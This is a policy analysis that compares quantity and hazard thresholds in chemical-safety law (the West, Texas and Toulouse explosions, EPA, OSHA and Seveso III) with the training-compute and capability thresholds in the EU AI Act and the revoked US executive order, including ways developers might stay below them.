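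Reactive hazards remain the main gap. In comments to EPA in May 2026, the Chemical Safety Board (2026) repeated its 2002 request to cover them and listed it as still open, though EPA has said it intends to review its list with such hazards in mind. The board also wants EPA to cover more flammable liquids, including mixtures, a request it made after investigating a tank fire at the Intercontinental Terminals Company. Similar accidents have continued. According to the consultancy Primatech's summary of the board's findings on a later accident, at a company called Optima, neither federal rule covered the drying process, and the board thought the reliance on fixed lists had contributed to the accident.

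### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company, in the small town of West, Texas, set off the ammonium nitrate stored there. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. An apartment complex stood about 450 feet away and a nursing home about 600 feet away, according to the Chemical Safety Board.

The company had told the authorities about both of its main hazardous chemicals. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers* gives the amounts it reported in 2012.

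| Chemical | Reported amount | EPA's Risk Management Program | OSHA's process safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anhydrous ammonia | 110,000 pounds | Covered, at 11 times the threshold | Listed, but the rule excludes retail facilities |
| Ammonium nitrate | 270 tons (540,000 pounds) | Not listed | Not listed |

Ammonium nitrate fits badly into the categories EPA used. It gives off no poisonous cloud in ordinary storage and does not burn by itself, but it feeds a fire and can detonate if heated or contaminated. OSHA had a standard for explosives, but the Chemical Safety Board found that it did not make clear its coverage of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate. As a result, the company's risk management plan dealt with ammonia instead. According to the Sentinel-Tribune, the plan submitted in 2011 gave the worst case as a release of 54,000 pounds of ammonia and did not list fire or explosion as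 a danger. That scenario was plausible because the gas can be lethal, as an EPA spokesman said, but the ammonia tanks survived the explosion.

People often cite West as a failure of the retail exemption, and the exemption is hard to defend. EPA's definition of a retail facility, which the military guide *Accidental Release Prevention Provisions* reproduces, depends mainly on whether more than half of a site's income comes from direct sales to end users. Two dealers could have identical ammonia tanks but different duties because one sells mostly to farmers and the other sells mostly to fellow dealers. Truthout's *Retail exemption shields some fertilizer facilities from stringent safety requirements* describes a site that claimed exemption from OSHA's rule based on its sales records. EPA did not reply when asked whether it had verified the claim. The resulting classification helped keep the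 site off a list for special OSHA inspections.

But removing the exemption would have brought only the ammonia at West under OSHA's rule. The team analysing the ammonia process might have noticed a combustible building full of ammonium nitrate nearby, though the rule would still not have covered the nitrate itself. The nitrate that exploded was missing from the lists of covered chemicals, a gap separate from the exemption.

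The Chemical Safety Board asked EPA to add fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate to its programme. It asked OSHA either to list the material with a suitable threshold or to revise the explosives standard, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2016). OSHA had meanwhile tried to narrow the retail exemption by reinterpreting its rule. In the Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion*, the Agricultural Retailers Association objected that applying a rule designed for manufacturing to fertiliser retailers would cost more than $100 million without improving safety, and pointed out that the ammonia tanks had held. That is true of West, but it does not show that ammonia tanks would hold in another accident. In 2016 a federal appeals court set the reinterpretation aside because OSHA had not followed the procedure for making a new standard.

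EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its January 2017 amendments and planned no immediate action, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*. EPA later called it a "priority chemical" for a review of its list, but thirteen years after the explosion the board's request is still open. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that more than 1,300 facilities in 47 states had reported holding ammonium nitrate, but flaws in the data prevented a complete count.

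### Toulouse and the condition of the stock

European law does list ammonium nitrate, but its thresholds have had to be corrected. On 21 September 2001, roughly 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in a store at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France, killing about 30 people and injuring thousands. The store held "off-specification" material, which had failed to meet the standard for sale. In 2003, European legislators amended the directive to set separate, much lower thresholds for such material. The current directive has four entries for ammonium nitrate.

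| Form of ammonium nitrate | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Compound fertiliser capable of self-sustaining decomposition | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Technical grade | 350 | 2,500 |
| Off-specification material and fertiliser that fails the detonation test | 10 | 50 |

Three hundred tonnes of sound fertiliser, stored alone, would not reach the lower tier, but the same weight of rejected material is six times the upper-tier quantity. The tier therefore depends on the condition of the stock as well as which chemical it is, and a site can change tier without receiving a new chemical. A small reprocessing plant enters the upper tier if customers return 60 tonnes of fertiliser that no longer meets the specification.

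The directive covered the Toulouse factory even before the new entry, because the factory held other dangerous substances. The new entry changes how much weight operators and inspectors must give to a pile of rejected material, and it extends the directive to sites that hold little else. It still depends on someone recognising that the material is off-specification and classifying it honestly.

The European figures give a mixed answer to West. The 270 tons of ammonium nitrate that the company reported in 2012 come to about 245 tonnes, which is a fifth of the lower-tier quantity if the material was of fertiliser grade. The 110,000 pounds of ammonia it reported come to 49.9 tonnes, just below the lower-tier quantity of 50. Neither stock alone would have brought the site under Seveso III. But ammonia is a flammable gas as well as a poison, and ammonium nitrate is an oxidiser, so both count towards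 the physical-hazard sum:

49.9/50 + 245/1,250 ≈ 0.998 + 0.196 = 1.19

On these figures, the summation rule would have put West in the lower tier, which does not require a safety report. The ammonia contributes more than four-fifths of the total, and a dealer with the same amount of fertiliser but no ammonia would have been outside the directive. Sound fertiliser explodes less readily than rejected material, which is a reason to set its threshold higher. But all the fertiliser West reported in 2012 came to only a fifth of Europe's lower-tier quantity, and the next year a fire there set off enough ammonium nitrate to kill 15 people.

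### Getting under the line

Some companies avoid a threshold by holding less of the chemical. *Accidental Release Prevention Provisions*, a guide for American military installations on EPA's rule, reports that many facilities changed their processes to stay below the thresholds after EPA published its list. It concludes that the rule has probably reduced risk "more by stimulating rule avoidance than by regulating specific processes".

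This may well be right, since a smaller stock is a more certain improvement than improved written procedures. But it is a judgement, and testing it would require counting the sites that avoided the rule and recording what each one did with the chemical. Part of that count is possible, because a site that leaves the programme has to deregister with EPA. It would miss any site that cut its stock before the first plans were due in June 1999, since such a site never had to file anything.

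The guide's main example is chlorine, for which EPA's threshold is 2,500 pounds. EPA counts each process separately, so an installation with 2,700 pounds divided among its sewage works, drinking-water plant and swimming pools would normally stay outside the rule. Two one-ton cylinders at the sewage works, 4,000 pounds in all, would be covered. If the manager later keeps only one cylinder, coverage ends, but the general duty clause still applies.

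How much safety the manager gains depends on how the chemical is divided among containers. EPA bases its worst-case release on the failure of a single vessel or pipe. Replacing a 4,000-pound tank with a 2,000-pound tank halves that release, but going from two separate 2,000-pound cylinders to one leaves it unchanged. Removing a cylinder still improves safety, because there is one fewer that could leak and a fire can no longer reach both, but the improvement is much smaller than the drop from 4,000 pounds to 2,000 suggests.

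Deliveries complicate this further. Suppose the works uses one cylinder a week. If it orders two at a time, it receives 26 deliveries a year of 4,000 pounds each, and if it orders one at a time, 52 deliveries of 2,000. Let *b* be the chance of a release on each trip and *k* the harm done per pound released. The expected harm from deliveries is then:

- two cylinders at a time: 26 × *b* × 4,000*k* = 104,000*bk*
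- one cylinder at a time: 52 × *b* × 2,000*k* = 104,000*bk*

If the lorry carries nothing else, the extra trips cancel out the smaller loads, and the works still gains from the smaller stock on site. But if the lorry carries ten cylinders to customers across the region and drops one at each stop, the town has a full lorry on its streets 52 times a year instead of 26, and its expected harm from deliveries doubles. The supplier may also keep a larger stock at its own depot to serve these customers. The lorry's journeys would not count towards the site's threshold, so the works would leave the programme in either case.

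A company can get below a threshold by replacing the listed chemical. This reduces the danger if the substitute is less hazardous, as when a company replaces chlorine with something safer, but a company can also escape its duties by switching to an unlisted chemical that reacts violently. A threshold also gives a site no incentive to reduce its quantities if the site could never get below it. EPA's 2024 requirement to assess safer technologies would apply to some of those sites. The Chemical Safety Board opposes EPA's plan to cut back the requirement and wants to extend it to every Program 3 process.

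### Accidents outside the rules

European accident statistics cannot show how many accidents happen below the thresholds. Seveso III defines a major accident as one at an establishment the directive covers, so an explosion that kills ten people at a warehouse it doesn't cover is not counted. The European Commission's low published totals therefore include only covered sites. To find the share of serious accidents that happen at other sites, national authorities would have to record serious chemical accidents at every workplace and then check which sites had reached a threshold.

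The American evidence is a little better. The 2002 study looked for incidents regardless of coverage, but only for reactive ones. Individual cases also show that a covered plant can contain an uncovered process. When floodwater cut the power at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, in August 2017, refrigerated organic peroxides warmed up, decomposed and caught fire. The Chemical Safety Board noted, in 2022 comments attached to its 2026 letter, that the part of the plant where this happened was not a process under EPA's programme.

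Serious accidents also happen at sites above the thresholds. At Honeywell's plant in Geismar, Louisiana, a release of hydrogen fluoride killed a worker in October 2021. An explosion in January 2023 released more than 800 pounds of hydrogen fluoride and 1,600 pounds of chlorine, and a third release seriously injured a contractor in June 2024. Honeywell had been auditing its own compliance every three years. The board argues that an outside audit after the first accident might have prevented the third. A count of accidents at uncovered sites would therefore be of little use unless it were compared with the number of sites above and below the thresholds and the amounts they hold. No regulator appears to have published such a comparison.

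### Whether a firm-size trigger would have done better

A trigger based on staff or revenue, written to spare small firms, would have exempted T2, which had 12 employees, whatever was in its reactor. The chemical lists did not cover T2's process either, but a longer list could have. A size trigger would probably also have exempted West Fertilizer, a local dealer, removing the duty that EPA's threshold did impose on it for 110,000 pounds of ammonia near a nursing home.

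The Toulouse factory belonged to a subsidiary of the oil group TotalFinaElf, so a size trigger would have covered it, but the directive already did. Judging the danger of the store required knowing the condition of the ammonium nitrate, not the owner's revenue. A size trigger would also give a large company the same duties whether it held one cylinder of chlorine or two, which would remove a legal reason to reduce its stock. To escape those duties, the company would probably sell the works to a smaller operator, and the chlorine would stay where it was.

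Arkema, a multinational, is the strongest example in favor of a size trigger. A duty on large chemical companies to study all their dangerous processes would have covered its peroxides, which EPA's list did not. The 2002 study also includes other large companies, among them Shell Chemical and BP Amoco. The duty would have helped in these cases because it did not depend on a list of substances. A legislature can get the same breadth without considering the owner's size, for instance by requiring a hazard study wherever a reaction could release more than a set amount of heat. That rule would also cover T2 if it required the company's chemist to keep testing past 380 °F.

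## Training compute tested as a hazard quantity

The EU AI Act uses training compute much as Seveso III uses tonnage, to identify the cases that bring the heaviest duties. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider, meaning whoever places the model on the market under its own name, can dispute that presumption. Seveso III puts an operator with ten tonnes of chlorine in its lower tier, whatever the operator argues about that particular chlorine.

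The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to Heim and Koessler, the criteria include the model's number of parameters, its number of users, and the amount and quality of its training data. Wide use could therefore help bring a model into the class.

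### Four figures and how officials chose them

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower figure. The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, which is hard for a developer to check. The guidelines use a simpler indication, which is that the model was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. This can be wrong in either direction. For example, the guidelines describe a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that only transcribes speech. It meets both criteria but is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and says it will base its enforcement on them.

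The Commission worked out the lower figure from a recital of the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. For many language models, a standard approximation gives the compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission estimated the compute of eight existing models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters at 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

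An earlier working paper proposed 10<sup>22</sup>, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The European Commission raised the figure after dropping several small models from its examples. It considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The kind of developer thus influenced the figure, even though it applies to all developers.

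The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that legislators set the higher European figure, 10<sup>25</sup>, to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. A Commission statement quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds that the capabilities of models above the figure were "not yet well enough understood". That is a good reason to study such models, but it differs from EPA's reasoning for chlorine, which started with the concentration that injures people.

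Until it was revoked, Executive Order 14110 in the United States required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Companies had to tell the government how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. Heim and Koessler say the order was aimed at future models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10<sup>26</sup>, though outside researchers estimated that one biological model had passed 10<sup>23</sup>.

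| Figure (FLOP) | Where | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | EU guidelines | Indicates a general-purpose model | Typical compute for about a billion parameters |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | Most advanced models of the time |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | US order, revoked | Reports to the government | Next generation of models |
| 10<sup>23</sup>, mainly biological data | US order, revoked | Reports to the government | No public derivation known |

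### Disputing the presumption and moving the figure

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate their chips before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring the total. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it.

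The provider can argue in the same notification that its model does not have high-impact capabilities. It bears the burden of proof and has to supply evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. Its duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk. EPA reasoned similarly when it refused to adjust its chemical thresholds for safety devices. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the model leaves the class until the facts change substantially. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

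The Act also requires the Commission to amend the 10<sup>25</sup> figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or chips have become more efficient. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, without a new law. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. That text shows no changes to Article 51 from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended other parts of the Act. Article 51 appears not to have changed since.

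Several governments wanted the threshold updated. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to comply. Providers of models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

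### Whether compute is good enough for a first look

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter. They compare it with EPA's ecological risk assessments, in which the agency does a full study only after finding that a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. On this view, a compute threshold only needs to separate the few models worth examining from the many that are not. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, pointing out that compute is essential to training, that developers can estimate it beforehand, and that others can verify it afterwards. Heim and Koessler add that companies that rent out computing power could confirm a developer's figures without seeing its data or the model's design.

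Cohere, which develops language models, argues that training compute is the wrong measure for the filter to use. Its paper summarises a longer essay by Sara Hooker, who led its research arm. Cleaner data, better model designs and techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model without much extra compute. A model's risk also depends on where people use it and what its developer has done to make it safe. The paper cites small models that outperform much larger ones, including Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, which beats BLOOM, with 176 billion.

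These examples are weaker than they look because they compare numbers of parameters, which are only one of the two variables in the compute formula. In the Commission's own list, a model with 600 million parameters used more compute than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The examples also compare newer models with older ones, so they reflect progress in methods as well as size. Aya is one of Cohere's own models, and the company had a commercial interest in how governments regulated developers like itself. Its statement that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds was already wrong for the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Heim and Koessler noted in the same month that one developer had officially reported passing it, and that others, including the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, had probably done so.

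The argument about risk is stronger, but Heim and Koessler concede most of it. They accept that compute should not decide which safeguards a developer needs, and they accuse Hooker of overlooking the limited role they give compute. Cohere suggests thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting operations, all of which Heim and Koessler could accept. The main disagreement is about the models a compute threshold misses. Developers have to evaluate harmless models above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it may get no evaluation unless the Commission notices and designates it.

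The European rule also uses training compute as more than a filter. Once a model exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, its developer immediately has duties beyond reporting and testing, which are to reduce risks and protect the model against theft. Heim and Koessler hoped that the codes of practice, which spell out how to comply, would vary these duties according to test results.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the 10<sup>25</sup> figure might miss the real source of new capabilities if growth through larger pretraining runs ends. More careful counting cannot solve this problem. Pretraining is the main stage of training on a large body of data, and almost every law on advanced AI assumed that capability would come from ever larger runs of it. By January 2025, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and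 were turning to "reasoning" models, which use more computation when they answer a question. Caputo presents the end of this growth as a possibility and acknowledges that experts disagreed about it.

### An input already spent

Quantity worked as a trigger for chlorine because the chlorine in the tank is what would poison the neighbours. Training compute does not meet that condition. The operations are finished before anyone uses the model, so they cannot harm anyone themselves, and only a file of parameters remains. Training compute is more like a chemist's years of schooling than the chlorine he stores, though a government might reasonably want to know about either.

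The tonnage of a chemical at a site limits how bad an accident there can be, but training compute does not limit the harm a model can do. A thief can copy all of a model's parameters and leave the original in place. The model could then help one attacker or ten thousand with no change in its training compute.

Executive Order 14110 also contained a threshold that more closely resembles a chemical inventory. Caputo notes that this threshold covered data centres able to perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Chips are a stock that an inspector can count in a particular building at a particular time, and their number limits how much computation the owner can do in a day. A centre running at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under twelve days. But such a threshold applies equally to a weather service with a large enough computer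 and a developer of dangerous models.

### More compute, more danger

Other things being equal, more chlorine makes a worse accident and more compute makes a better model, but the other things change faster in AI than in chemistry. With a given method, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as compute rises, while its practical abilities improve less regularly. Pistillo and colleagues cite GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic. Performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and then kept improving. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. But a developer who needs to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task may care only whether it fully succeeds, and a small increase in compute might be enough for that.

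Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. Heim and Koessler report that performance on some of those tasks improved again with even more compute.

Comparisons between generations are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training compute, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5. If this outside estimate is right, ranking the two models by compute reverses their order by capability. Both could still be well above 10<sup>25</sup>, in which case the filter would have caught them both. A threshold only has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, so a mistaken ranking matters mainly when the two models fall on different sides of it.

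### Counting before anyone trains the model

Compute does best on early measurement. A developer can estimate the total from the planned design, or from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they run in seconds, *H* their top speed and *U* the share of that speed they achieve on average. Training one model in the European Commission's list took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumes they averaged half that speed, which gives a total of about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 35 percent, the total would be about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

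To allow for this uncertainty, the guidelines accept any method accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An error of that size would be serious for a chlorine tank, because the upper-tier threshold is only two and a half times the lower one, but it matters less for AI, where the two European compute thresholds differ by a factor of 100.

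Deciding which compute to count takes more judgement than counting it. The Commission includes the compute used to generate private training data, even for discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. It excludes compute spent on safety tests, on failed experiments that only informed the staff, and on separate models that score the main model's answers during training. Chemical operators have fewer such decisions to make, though the disputes over goods in transit and fuel in parked aircraft show that they have some.

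Outsiders have much more difficulty determining a model's training compute than an inspector has measuring a chemical with a gauge. No public compute estimates appear to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026 (the most advanced models whose developers keep the parameters private). The Commission can demand figures from providers, but journalists, researchers and competitors cannot easily check which models should be in the class.

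### The same figure, two years later

Five thousand pounds of acrolein are as poisonous now as when EPA listed the chemical, but 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can train a more capable model each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, the compute needed to match an older model after *t* years is the original amount divided by *r<sup>t</sup>*. Pistillo and colleagues cite research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, which makes *r* about 2.5. The table also includes two faster rates.

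| Yearly improvement | Compute that matches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP two years later | Years until 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.0 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.6 |

At any of these rates, a developer could within about five years build the equivalent of a 2023 systemic-risk model with an amount of compute that the Commission treats as typical of small general-purpose models. This assumes that improvement is steady and applies equally to every ability, which is unlikely. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to respond.

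Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on what it marks. One that marks a fixed level of capability has to fall as efficiency improves, while one that marks the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs, which had been growing about fourfold a year. With a starting point of 10<sup>25</sup> and the middle row of the table, the first kind would be at 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years and the second at 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about 144 times higher.

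The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities points to the second kind, and the European Commission agrees that the threshold is meant to move. A moving threshold would suit France and Germany. But a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2023 can still do so after better models appear. Raising the threshold is a sound safety decision only if testing has shown that the older models are fairly harmless, or if society has learned to cope with them. Heim and Koessler give both as reasons to raise a threshold, and an increase in dangerous actors as a reason to lower it. They also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. Effective compute tracks the danger more closely, much as EPA's adjustment for evaporation did for liquids, but it is much harder to measure.

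### Below 10<sup>25</sup>

A firm that removes a cylinder of chlorine has less chlorine to release. Heim and Koessler argue that compute works the same way, because a developer that trains with less of it, using the same methods, gets a less capable model. This makes compute harder to game than a test score. But the argument assumes that methods stay the same, and a developer can change them in at least three ways to recover the lost capability.

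One is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a parent that it never sells, then distils it into a product using 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, including the compute used to generate the parent's outputs. The product is below the threshold even though much of its ability came from a training run at five times the threshold. The exclusion is practical when the parent is someone else's model, because the developer may not know how much compute went into it. It is harder to justify when the same company trained both. Developers also have commercial reasons to distil, because small models are cheaper to run, so a distilled model is poor evidence that anyone was avoiding the rule.

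Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run, such as further training, can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. If the original provider makes them, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, and the added compute counts toward its total. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a different company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A company could therefore take a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and add 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> of its own, just under a third. The total would be about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but neither company would have reached the threshold that applies to it.

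The third way is to use more compute when the model runs. Pistillo and colleagues note that a popular model can use several orders of magnitude more compute answering its users than it used in training. Most of that comes from the number of users and does not make any single answer better. A reasoning model, however, spends extra compute on each hard question and often answers it better as a result. Neither kind of use counts toward the Act's figure. A developer with a fixed budget could train a model to just under 10<sup>25</sup> and use the rest for longer reasoning. Chemical companies can similarly replace a listed substance with an unlisted one that is just as reactive.

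Cohere warned in 2024 that thresholds would encourage developers to game them. Confirming this would require evidence that training runs cluster just below a threshold, and secrecy about compute makes that evidence hard to collect.

### Two classes compared with two tiers

The European rules for AI and for chemicals both have a lighter and a heavier set of duties, but they are built differently.

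| | Seveso III | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter class | Notification and a policy for preventing major accidents | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Heavier class adds | Safety report and emergency plans | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Gap between the figures | 2.5 times for chlorine, 10 for petrol | 100 times |
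| Unit | Everything at one establishment | One model |
| Way out above the line | A change in the law for the whole substance | A Commission decision on one model |
| Who can change the figures | Parliament and Council | The Commission |

A lower-tier chemical site has to prevent the same kind of accident as an upper-tier one, but the AI Act's lighter duties are mostly meant to inform companies that build on a model and to protect copyright holders. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The provider of a model at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore has no reduced version of the safety duties, whereas a site with 24 tonnes of chlorine already has most of a safety programme. This gives AI providers more reason than chemical operators to care which side of the threshold they are on.

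The Act also has no summation rule. A company with ten models at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each has used nine times the threshold in total, but none of its models reaches it. The chlorine distributor with thirty small depots is in the same position. The one exception is when a developer combines the parameters of two models into one. The guidelines then add their compute together, so two models at 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP become one at 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. OSHA's rule similarly adds together the contents of two tanks if a pipe connects them.

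Under the AI Act, a provider can rebut the presumption for a single model by showing that it is not among the most advanced. Article 4 of Seveso III similarly allows the exclusion of substances that cannot cause a major accident, but each exclusion requires a new law and applies to everyone who holds the substance. Deciding model by model makes sense for a proxy as rough as compute, because more of the models it covers will be harmless.

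But the comparison with other models is an odd test of safety. A model that would have failed it in 2024 might pass two years later because competitors had released better ones, even if its own capabilities hadn't changed. The Commission can remedy this by designating a model even after accepting the provider's arguments. Designation is the AI Act's counterpart to Seveso III's Note 5 on unclassified materials such as waste. But a chemical operator must classify its own waste, whereas a provider whose model is below 10<sup>25</sup> can wait for the Commission to act.

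### A separate figure for biology

Chemical law gives each dangerous substance its own threshold quantity, and the US training-compute threshold for biological models was an attempt to do the same for AI. It was a thousand times lower than the general threshold. For comparison, Seveso III's lower-tier quantity for chlorine is 500 times lower than the one for ordinary flammable liquids.

Some evidence supports a lower figure. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would miss nearly all of them. However, Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is the right measure for these tools at all, because data quality affects their capabilities much more and researchers have published little on how those capabilities grow with compute.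 A regulator might also struggle with supervision because so many laboratories could afford runs of this size. Heim and Koessler are slightly more hopeful about using compute as a measure for large language models trained on biological sequences. EPA could defend chlorine's low threshold with a toxicity measurement, but nobody seems to have published anything comparable for 10<sup>23</sup>.

The word "primarily" created a further gap. A model could be trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a third of them on biological sequences. The biological part alone would be 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 300 times the special figure. But because the data is not primarily biological, the general figure would apply, and the model would be just under it. EPA avoids this problem for toxic mixtures by counting the weight of the toxic part. A similar rule for AI would count the operations spent on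 biological data, although a model may combine what it learns from sequences with what it learns from ordinary text.

### How many models each figure will catch

When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10<sup>23</sup> and another 126 that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10<sup>25</sup> and two above 10<sup>26</sup> in April 2025. Roughly one general-purpose model in ten was therefore in the heavier class, compared with 43 percent of Seveso sites.

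Kumar and Manning forecast how quickly the numbers will grow. They projected that the world's total computing power for AI would multiply by a median of about 4.1 each year, and assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent afterwards. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median number of models at the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

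| End of year | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

If the Commission raised its threshold tenfold, it would gain about two years, because the median for 10<sup>26</sup> at the end of 2028 is close to the median for 10<sup>25</sup> at the end of 2026.

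The intervals understate the uncertainty in these forecasts. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count fell within the predicted range, but they had built the method using data from those same years. The database also includes only notable models, so it probably undercounts. On the other hand, some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, and others may generate only images or video and so fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. The totals are best read as forecasts of how many models will exist above each threshold, not how many the Commission will have to supervise.

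Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the technology. Every three months, a regulator could identify the largest existing model and apply the rules to any new model trained in the following three months with at least a tenth as much compute. The number of newly covered models would then stay at about 15 a year through 2028. A steady number would suit an agency with a fixed staff, and the threshold fits the Act's emphasis on the most advanced models. The chemical equivalent would be to set the chlorine threshold at a tenth of the largest tank in the country. A new depot could then fall outside the law because a competitor had built a bigger tank.

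## Measured capability tested as a hazard classification

Testing what a model can do avoids one weakness of counting computation, because the result does not depend on whether the developer used a huge training run or a clever method. The closest equivalent in chemical law is hazard classification, which comes before anyone counts tonnes. An operator with ten tonnes of liquid cannot apply Seveso III until it knows whether the liquid is a poison, a fuel or neither. A capability threshold similarly identifies the kind and severity of a model's danger, but it doesn't measure how much of that danger is present.

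### From a test result to a hazard class

The EU's regulation on classification and labelling converts test results into hazard categories using fixed cut-offs. For acute poisons, the usual measure is the dose or concentration that kills half the animals in a test.

| Category | Swallowed (milligrams per kilogram of body weight) | Vapour inhaled for four hours (milligrams per litre of air) |
|---|---|---|
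| 1 | Up to 5 | Up to 0.5 |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Over 0.5, up to 2 |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Over 2, up to 10 |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Over 10, up to 20 |

Seveso III sets its threshold quantities by these categories. A liquid whose vapour kills half the test animals at 0.5 milligrams per litre is in class H1, but if that takes 0.6 milligrams, the liquid is in H2 and a site can hold ten times as much of it before the directive applies.

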